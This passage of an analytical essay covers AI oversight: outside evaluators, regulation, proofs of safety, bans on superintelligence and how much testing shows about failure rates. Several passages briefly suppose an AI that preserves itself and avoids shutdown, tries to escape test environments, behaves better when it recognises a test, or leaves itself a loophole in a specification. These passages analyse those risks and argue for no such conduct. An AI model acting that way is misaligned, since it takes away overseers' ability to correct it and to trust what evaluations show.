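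METR's independence also has limits. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic also invited METR to review it. Experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will be invited again.

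On 15 October, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic set out three levels of access for evaluators. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may dispute publicly. At the third, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data and the models' architecture. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from the November assessment. It is a clear improvement, but Anthropic still grants the access and could presumably end it.

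### Capture, delay, open weights and China

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. The companies would supply most of the money for Hassabis's body and much of the expertise for any agency, and they are already helping to write the rules. In its June framework, Anthropic says that federal law should override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked bill that the company had drafted for Congress. Nathan Calvin argued that the bill would override significant parts of state law while making it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos.

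Moving the work into government would not remove every conflict of interest. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, welcomes testing before release but wants independent experts involved, because the US government has considered taking a stake in AI companies. Under the accord, each signatory will hire its own auditor. Anthropic's framework suggests that companies could pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly, and that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would protect evaluators' independence better than most rules, because a developer couldn't reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

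Delay is the objection that has most affected policy. The first draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with each model. According to Tech Times, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called the president to oppose it, and the final version allowed 30 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14. Thirty days is short compared with the years it takes to certify a new airliner, and it may be too short for a proper review, since METR spent 78 days at Anthropic on a few key questions. But reviewers who are already inside the company can examine its data and safeguards during training and use the last 30 days for the final version.

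Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download their weights. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have saved. Any decision about such a model has to come before release. Hassabis would apply his tests to all frontier models, open or closed. Lehane warns against turning safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name", and argues that most open models are not at the frontier and compete on cost and control.

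Lehane's point is reasonable for today's rules, but a model doesn't become harmless when a better one overtakes it. If Hassabis's body keeps raising its thresholds as the best models improve, an open model could escape testing even though it has the same abilities that made an earlier model count as frontier. Anthropic's compute threshold doesn't rise, but its framework exempts any developer below both the revenue and the spending limits, however dangerous its model. A fixed threshold based on what a model can do would close both gaps, and Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense over time.

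The last objection is that American rules would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks used this argument against the 90-day review. It gained force in July, when *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shock caused by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and President Xi's continued support for open models. No Chinese developer has signed the accord.

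Hassabis answers this objection by proposing to test every frontier model that enters the American market, including foreign ones. That would remove the commercial disadvantage at home, but people could still use foreign models elsewhere, including to attack American computers. He and OpenAI therefore want common international standards to follow. The objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a 30-day review, which would delay a company by a month at most. It is also weaker for some dangers than for others. Being ahead of China could help the United States defend itself against hackers, but it wouldn't protect the country from an American model that its developer couldn't control.

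## The case for requiring proof of safety, or prohibiting superintelligence

A 30-day review works only if somebody can tell within 30 days whether a model is safe. Some stricter critics would let a developer release a powerful system only after showing, with numbers, that the risk is extremely low, however long that takes. Others doubt that anyone could show this for a superintelligence, and they want governments to prohibit it.

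### An airworthiness certificate for AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He compared his plan to the safety car that slows a race in dangerous conditions without ending it. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, replied in The Guardian that September. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he wrote that a new aircraft can enter service only after it passes every test and the government issues an airworthiness certificate, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

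Russell and Amodei agree more than their metaphors suggest. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. But he also finds in Amodei's essay the rule he wants, that a model with certain abilities must be certified against defined safety criteria. Such a rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Under Russell's rule, that answer would have been enough to stop the release.

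InternetUA reports that Russell wants the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system kept to about one in 100 million per year. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. That is roughly 1 per cent a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

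A one in 100 million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year, about as many people as a small airliner carries, so the limit is less extreme than it may look. It is harder to say what the developer would have to prove. Russell acknowledged in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI. Two years earlier, in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he made the same comparison and pointed out that the opacity of current models makes such a standard difficult to apply.

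Russell proposes starting with "red lines", specific things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. These are easier to recognise than harm in general, but a system could avoid all of them and still cause a disaster by doing something nobody had listed.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should manage. His licensing tiers would set the burden of proof according to a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one of these would face light rules, while a system strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan before training and of a safety case guaranteeing low risk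 before release. Aguirre would allow no system above a fixed amount of computing power until countries agreed to raise the cap.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Testing alone could hardly show that a system meets a limit as low as Russell's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, sets out a research programme for producing stronger evidence. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

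A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things besides the AI. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, a program that checks whether the AI satisfies the specification in the modelled world. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible, or set an upper limit on the probability of one. Society would choose the acceptable probability, ideally through public deliberation.

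Suppose a small neural network controls the inlet valve of a water tank that must never fill above 5 metres. It reads a gauge once a minute and then opens or closes the valve. The world model consists of four facts:

- With the valve open, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute.
- The valve takes up to a minute to close.
- With the valve closed, the level can't rise.
- The gauge is accurate to within 0.05 metres.

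The verifier first checks that the network signals the valve to close whenever the reading is above 4.5 metres. This is easy for such a small network. If it has one input and a single layer of 20 units, each replacing negative sums with zero, a graph of its output consists of at most 21 straight segments. The verifier can check every segment and therefore every possible reading, including those nobody would think to test.

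The rest is arithmetic. The worst case begins with a reading of exactly 4.5 metres when the true level is 4.55. The valve stays open for another minute, the next reading triggers the order to close, and the valve takes a full minute to obey:

4.5 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 4.95 metres.

The same reasoning applies at every later reading, so a tank that starts below 4.5 metres will never overflow. A reviewer doesn't need to know how the network learned or why it works.

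All of this depends on the world model. If someone leaves a hatch open and rain pours in, the level will rise with the valve closed and the tank may overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the system in use for signs that the model is wrong, and keep a backup ready. They also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a million chance of error each minute, the result for a year is:

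(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵²⁵ ⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The proof would then guarantee only a 59 per cent chance of a year without an overflow. The real chance could be much better, because most errors in the model wouldn't cause one. But to guarantee a risk of no more than one in 100 million a year with such a proof, engineers would have to reduce the chance of a modelling error to about two in 100 trillion per minute. They could hardly justify that figure for a system that deals with people, though they might for a sealed tank.

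### When the specification is "do not harm people"

Now suppose a general agent runs the whole water company, and its specification is that it must not harm people. All three parts become much harder to supply:

| Part | Tank controller | Agent that must not harm people |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Four facts about a valve, a tank and a gauge | How customers, staff, other companies and other AI systems react to anything the agent does |
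| Specification | The level stays at or below 5 metres | No agreed definition of harm, or of causing it |
| Verifier | Checks 21 segments and adds four numbers | Must check long plans in settings that nobody has listed |

If the agent shuts off a district's water to repair a cracked main, a patient there who needs water for home dialysis might fall ill. If it leaves the main alone, contaminated water might make hundreds of people ill. A rule against causing any harm could forbid both choices. A rule that permits the lesser harm requires the agent to predict and compare illnesses, so the specification has to include the whole world model.

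Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid actions that the agent *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs. A third option is to use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of contaminated samples. This may work until an agent tries hard to lower the number, for example by taking fewer samples from old pipes.

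Human behaviour is also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids having to predict exactly what anyone will do, but the range is difficult to choose. The proof won't cover anything customers do outside the range, but if the range includes drinking drain cleaner, almost nothing a company sells can be proved harmless.

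The programme is much more promising for narrower products. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in approved places. These machines could limit the damage from a dangerous AI system without anybody having to certify the AI. A whole product may also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and whatever is in front of it, even though nobody can write a complete formal definition of a pedestrian.

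### Whether the world is too complex to model

One objection is that no model of the world could be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect understanding of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This avoids overstating safety, but where people are involved, the guarantee may become too weak to meet Russell's limit.

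They also argue that an accurate model of the world must be possible, since an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have one. This reply is less convincing, because the AI's model may be as opaque as the rest of the system, and reviewers need one they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, which they say would amount to an AGI.

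Their best reply is that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, but in a world model they are at least written down. Someone who reads the four facts about the tank can ask about rain, but would have to guess what the testers assumed if given a list of successful tests instead.

Researchers are also trying to make learned models easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which agents learn world models whose error can be measured, and proposes that agents keep refining and verifying these models as they act. Measured error is useful while conditions resemble those already seen, but a superintelligence would probably create conditions nobody has seen.

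### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that proving even simple facts about software took a lot of specialised labour. They proposed training AI to do this work. One model would translate existing mathematics into a formal language, another would try to prove the results, and each success would become training material.

By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which suggests that it can do much of this work. A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm each step of a formal proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI or read everything it wrote.

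Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the other two parts. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem states: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. But a safety proof for the water company's agent would start from a definition of harm and a description of the company's surroundings, which might fill thousands of pages, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof even if the definition was bad.

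AI could also help write the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them give different answers. People would notice more mistakes but would still have to decide which answer was right in each case. If the system that drafted the definition resembled the one under review, they would also have to consider whether it had left itself a loophole.

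Some proofs may also stay out of reach, however much labour is available. The tank's network was easy to verify because it had a single input. With many inputs, units can be active or inactive in different combinations, up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) for a network of 300 units. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to complete a proof, and frontier models are vastly larger than 300 units. A proof is also impossible if the property does not hold.

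A more practical use of easily obtained proofs is to require one with each product of an AI system instead of trying to prove the AI itself safe. A superintelligence could design a controller for the water tank and attach a proof that the tank can't overflow. An engineer could then use the controller without trusting the superintelligence. But the proof would cover only the controller, not anything else the superintelligence did while designing it.

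### The impossibility arguments

Other critics argue that mathematics rules out certifying a superintelligence. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave the best-known argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), and it is short:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker that can take any program, with its data, and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
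3. The new program harms people only if the original finishes, so the checker's verdict also reveals whether the original finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 generalises the result to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. These properties include "never harms anyone" and "always obeys its owner". Alfonseca and colleagues add that nobody could always tell whether a program is superintelligent.

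Rice's theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer about every possible program. A certifier can refuse any program whose safety it can't determine. Developers can also design a particular program to be easy to prove safe, as the tank controller shows. The theorem applies equally to aircraft software, which regulators certify every year.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

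The theorem does suggest that a developer can't train a model by any method it likes and expect a universal test to settle whether the result is safe. If a proof is possible, the developer will probably have to design the system with the proof in mind. This applies especially to an agent that can write and run any program, because its safety depends on programs that don't exist yet. Its designer could let it run only programs that come with their own proofs, but would still have to specify what must be proved about them.

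Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case, most fully in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He argues that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, since anyone who could would be equally intelligent. He also argues that a complete explanation of its decisions would be too complex for people to understand, and that a simpler one would leave something out. Finally, he points out that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, so verification can never provide complete certainty.

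These arguments are good reasons to doubt claims of certainty, but certification has never required certainty. A spectator can't predict a chess program's next move but can be confident that it will be legal. Engineers can end the chain of verifiers with a checking program short enough for many people to inspect. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, and that those who want to build one should have to show how. That supports refusing permission now, but it doesn't prove that permission could never be justified.

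### The case for prohibition

Even without an impossibility theorem, supporters of prohibition can argue that nobody knows how to state what safety would require of a superintelligence, and that the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it. According to Hindustan Times, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would inevitably lead to disaster. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

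Russell told NDTV that he doubts people could learn from accidents with superintelligence as they did from air crashes. He argued that a system with its own plans would have no reason to cause a limited disaster, because governments might respond by shutting the industry down. If it did cause a disaster, he expects that people couldn't regain control. His argument assumes a system that plans far ahead and acts to preserve itself, so it hardly applies to weaker systems, whose accidents could still provide warnings.

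The argument is also a reason not to rely on a certificate at release, because people could lose control of a system during training. Russell wants countries to guarantee that a system people could lose control of "cannot be built, let alone deployed".

His position and Miotti's therefore have the same effect for now, since nobody can supply the proof, but they could differ later. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Russell gave Handelsblatt nearly the same conditions for AGI. Because development could go ahead once the conditions were met, such a prohibition is an approval system under which nothing has yet been approved. If Yampolskiy's conclusion is correct, the conditions could never be met.

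According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and proposes delaying it until 2040. That would give researchers time to work on specifications and world models, though it wouldn't guarantee that they succeed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but a weaker one to Russell, who wants developers to show that their precautions are enough before they go further.

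### What a prohibition would cost

The main argument against prohibition is the loss of benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rodriguez replies that a halt on new models would leave existing ones in use, and people are far from making the most of them. Using existing models more fully would reduce the loss, but wouldn't eliminate it if Amodei is right about what stronger models could do.

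A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 30 million lives. It would save more people than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

A 20-year prohibition would need to reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten could accept even that, if the prohibition removed most of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should reject both. The calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also values future generations will accept a much longer delay. It also assumes that the delay makes the eventual system safer. If it doesn't, the delay would lead to deaths without any benefit.

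### Whether anyone could enforce it

A company that stops alone may achieve little. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading companies paused, those behind them would catch up, and all of them would take more risks. His argument is reasonable, although Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the article. The argument applies to voluntary pauses but not to a rule that binds everyone. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts from a conversation with Russell that Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would stop if everybody else did.

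Governments would have to make that agreement and check that everyone kept it. Aguirre would enforce it through computer chips. Software is easy to copy and change, but the most powerful AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and very hard to make. Manufacturers could build in locks that make a chip reveal its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renews its licence. Russell told ERR's *TI pioneer* that nobody can stop software from spreading and that the lock therefore has to be in the hardware.

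This is a practical way to detect and stop very large projects, especially while few companies can make the chips. It is less reliable over decades, because chips already in use may lack the locks and better training methods could let a smaller group build a dangerous system with fewer chips. Whoever controls the licences would also have great power over everyone else's computers.

Russell's precedent for international agreement is the ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries cooperated because the damage threatened all of them, as loss of control over AI would. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other gases, and no country expected CFCs to give it military dominance. A government that believes it could control a superintelligence has a much stronger reason to cheat. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if governments share Russell's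 view that the first country to build a superintelligence would be in as much danger as the rest.

### What the law would prohibit

Defining superintelligence is a separate problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to treating AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence, and compares it with electricity and the internet. If they are right, nobody could build a superintelligence, so a ban that applied only to superintelligence would do no harm, and any harm would come from the substitute definition the law used to decide which projects to stop.

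Aguirre wants prohibited work to be defined as precisely as possible, so he favours defining it by the amount of computation used. Governments already use similar proxies for danger. Uranium counts as highly enriched once 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, although its properties don't change suddenly at that point. But enrichment measures how close the material is to what a bomb needs, whereas computation is a much looser guide to what a model can do. A limit on computation could block a large model that predicts the weather and allow a smaller agent that can improve itself. If the law instead prohibited "superintelligence" by name, a court would have to decide whether a system qualified, probably after someone had built it.

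## Whether testing can show a low enough failure rate

Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year and aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour both limit how often a system may fail. The most direct way to check that a system meets such a limit is to run it and count its failures, but for the strictest limits the record would have to be impossibly long. If this method worked for general AI, an authority could approve a model on its record, without listing its functions or demanding a proof.

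### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, for example, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one per 1,000 hours. This bound assumes that the system stays the same, that testers notice every failure, and that test conditions resemble real use.

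As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a test with no failures would have been at most 5 per cent. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough.

Testers need three billion hours without a failure to get the bound down to one in a billion per hour. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would also have to show that the repair hadn't introduced a new one.

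### The classic arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was slightly different, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

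They also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. But somebody must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. This is a serious obstacle for general AI, because a lawyer may need a day to check a long legal analysis that a computer produced in a minute.

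Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance of no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one, is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. A developer's good reputation adds less assurance than one might expect. If its last ten products all met a strict target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, but only if the new product is similar to the old ones. The researchers knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

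Computers have become much faster since then. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that simulation had made much longer tests practical. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

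### What aviation relies on instead

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for three billion hours. DO-178 sets no figure for the probability of software errors, because those who drafted an early version looked for a way to estimate it and found none that they trusted enough. Littlewood and Strigini complained that aviation had settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification", meaning guidelines on good practice and documentation.

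Rushby offers a way to connect good practice to a failure rate, which addresses the conundrum he raised about evidence of correctness. Careful development can't show that software is perfect, but it can make perfection more likely, and perfect software never fails. So:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails.

He suggests that Level A development might reduce the first figure to one in 10,000, and extensive testing of whole aircraft might reduce the second to one in 1,000. The product is one in ten million, which is 100 times worse than the target but far better than testing alone could establish. Rushby also attributes aviation's safety record to careful investigation of incidents, slow changes in design and the similarity of one airliner to the next. These make service experience with one aircraft informative about another.

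The first step of this argument is weaker for a learned system. If developers know that a network misreads 2 per cent of images, they know it is imperfect, so the argument has to rely entirely on testing. Service experience also transfers less well between general models, because a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked.

### Adding prior evidence without exaggerating it

Evidence about design can still shorten a test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a "prior", their beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. A prior chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than the evidence justifies. To avoid this, conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with the beliefs the assessor can defend.

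Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its cars are at least as safe. Now suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people, perhaps because a simple, well-verified system can stop them. The most pessimistic reading is that the cars only just meet that goal, and that in the other 10 per cent of cases they are barely worse than people. After 69 million clean miles, the first possibility would have had a 99.2 per cent chance of producing the record and the second 47.1 per cent:

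(0.9 × 0.992) ÷ (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.471) ≈ 0.95.

The test is a quarter as long. But with only 10 per cent prior confidence, the company would need 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

The method is sound, but a frontier developer would have trouble justifying the 90 per cent. Even small doubts matter a great deal. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that a system meets the one in a billion target, but thinks it could fail once in 1,000 uses if that judgement is wrong. The risk on the next use could then be:

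0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where an accepted safety claim was badly wrong.

### A billion sessions without a failure

General AI can accumulate test evidence faster than aircraft because thousands of copies can run at once. A popular system could quickly reach a billion sessions, and if none of them failed, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about three per billion sessions. If people used the system a billion times a day, that bound would still allow about three failures every day, even though it is numerically close to aviation's standard.

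More use doesn't solve this problem, because it increases the evidence and the exposure equally. After T days without a failure at any steady volume, the bound is 3 ÷ T failures a day. To show that a system will cause no more than one disaster per decade, its operator would need 30 years without one, whether the system handles a million sessions a day or a billion. The developer could instead run far more sessions a day in testing than the public will, but fitting 30 years of use into one year would take 30 times the computing power of the service itself, plus some way to judge all the answers.

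These figures also depend on the rule's assumptions, including that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers notice only one failure in 100, a billion sessions with no noticed failures put an upper bound of 300 per billion on the true rate. A poisoner who gets useful advice from an AI system has no reason to report it, and a security flaw in code the system writes may stay hidden for years. A developer can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known failures among the sessions, although the planted failures will resemble ones that somebody has already thought of.

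The record must also distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a car's safety monitor, which can brake needlessly or miss a real danger. The paper shows that a log which counts failures without separating these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Sorting the failures takes work, because a safe stop doesn't show that the car needed to brake, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. An AI company has the same difficulty when a safeguard interrupts an agent halfway through a task.

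Sessions must also be independent. Copies of one model have the same weights and so the same weaknesses. If a billion sessions consisted of a million tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with much the same result, the evidence would be closer to that from a million independent sessions, and the bound would rise to three per million. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks from AI agents, allows for this when it calculates margins of error. It has 76 source tasks, and it resamples whole tasks rather than individual test cases because cases from the same task are related.

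A system whose failures come in rare clusters can also pass every test if no cluster has started yet. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor can't rule out such clusters and starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests will eventually reduce the confidence they can justify. Clusters would also concentrate the harm. A system that averages three failures a day could go a year without any, then have about 1,100 in one day when a news event triggers the same fault in every copy.

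Finally, future use must resemble past use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. People find new tasks for a general model all the time, and some people deliberately search for inputs that make it fail. A prompt that nobody typed in a billion ordinary sessions could become common the day after someone publishes it. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would also violate this requirement.

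### A failure that can happen only once

A failure rate is useful when people can survive some failures, count them and improve the system. Russell doubts they could do this with a superintelligence. If developers release one and no disaster follows, the chance of disaster per release could still be as high as 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After ten releases without a disaster, that upper bound is still 26 per cent. Demonstrating Russell's limit this way would take 300 million years without a disaster.

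Experience with earlier, weaker systems can't make up for the missing years unless those systems are similar in the ways that matter, and a superintelligence would differ in the abilities that make it dangerous. Developers could instead count warning signs, such as attempts to escape from a test environment, which may be common enough to measure. A fall in these counts would be encouraging, but nobody could calculate the rate of disasters from them without knowing how many warning signs there are for each disaster. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same difficulty in relating near misses by self-driving cars to accidents.

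### When a weaker bound is enough

Many uses don't need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which a safety analysis could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection had to provide the rest. The amount of testing required then becomes manageable:

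| Claim | Tolerated rate | Clean record needed | Practical before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund assistant with a €100 limit makes a wrong payment | 1 in 1,000 sessions (illustrative) | 3,000 checked sessions | Yes |
| Nuclear protection software fails when needed | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 realistic tests | Often, in simulation |
| A self-driving car is as safe as the average American driver | 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | Hardly |
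| An aircraft system fails catastrophically | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No |
| People lose control of a superintelligence | 1 in 100 million years | 300 million years | No |

Limits on a general model's tools and outputs can move a use up this table. The €100 limit makes the refund assistant acceptable because the limit applies whatever the model does.

Staged exposure can help with uses in the middle. Bishop and colleagues propose letting a small fleet operate first and calculating a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk stays acceptable. Safe operation extends the horizon, though a growing fleet reaches it sooner. For a new product, this works better than a claim about its entire lifetime, because a regulator can approve the next few months and then reassess.

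But staging makes failure unlikely only if there is already good evidence that the system is reliable. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a system has run without failure should give it a 90 per cent chance of running for another ninth of its operating time so far without one, but only a 10 per cent chance of reaching ten times that operating time. Small stages do limit how many people the first failure affects, which helps if the failure is mild enough to learn from. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that accepting a weaker requirement for a new system is a social and political decision about risk, which can't be made on technical evidence.

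In shadow operation, a system makes decisions that nobody carries out, and reviewers compare them with what people did. The maintenance agent could recommend which inspection records to close while mechanics continued to make the decisions. This produces realistic evidence without endangering an aircraft, but it doesn't show how the agent would deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, because the mechanics' decisions determine what happens next.

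Suppose the airline wants the agent to draft these closures for a mechanic to release, and a regulator will tolerate one wrong draft in 10,000. The airline would need about 30,000 correct drafts from one fixed version of the agent, covering its real mix of aircraft, seasons and faults. Independent inspectors would have to check the drafts against the aircraft, and planted errors would be used to estimate how many mistakes the inspectors miss. Multiple drafts based on the same record would count as little more than one. The airline would also have to show that the agent can't bypass the mechanic and close a record, and that mechanics catch wrong drafts. If the airline later let the agent close records itself, the 30,000 drafts would still be evidence of accuracy, but the airline would have to show a much lower error rate because an error could now reach an aircraft in flight.

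## Whether tests predict behaviour when the system can recognise them

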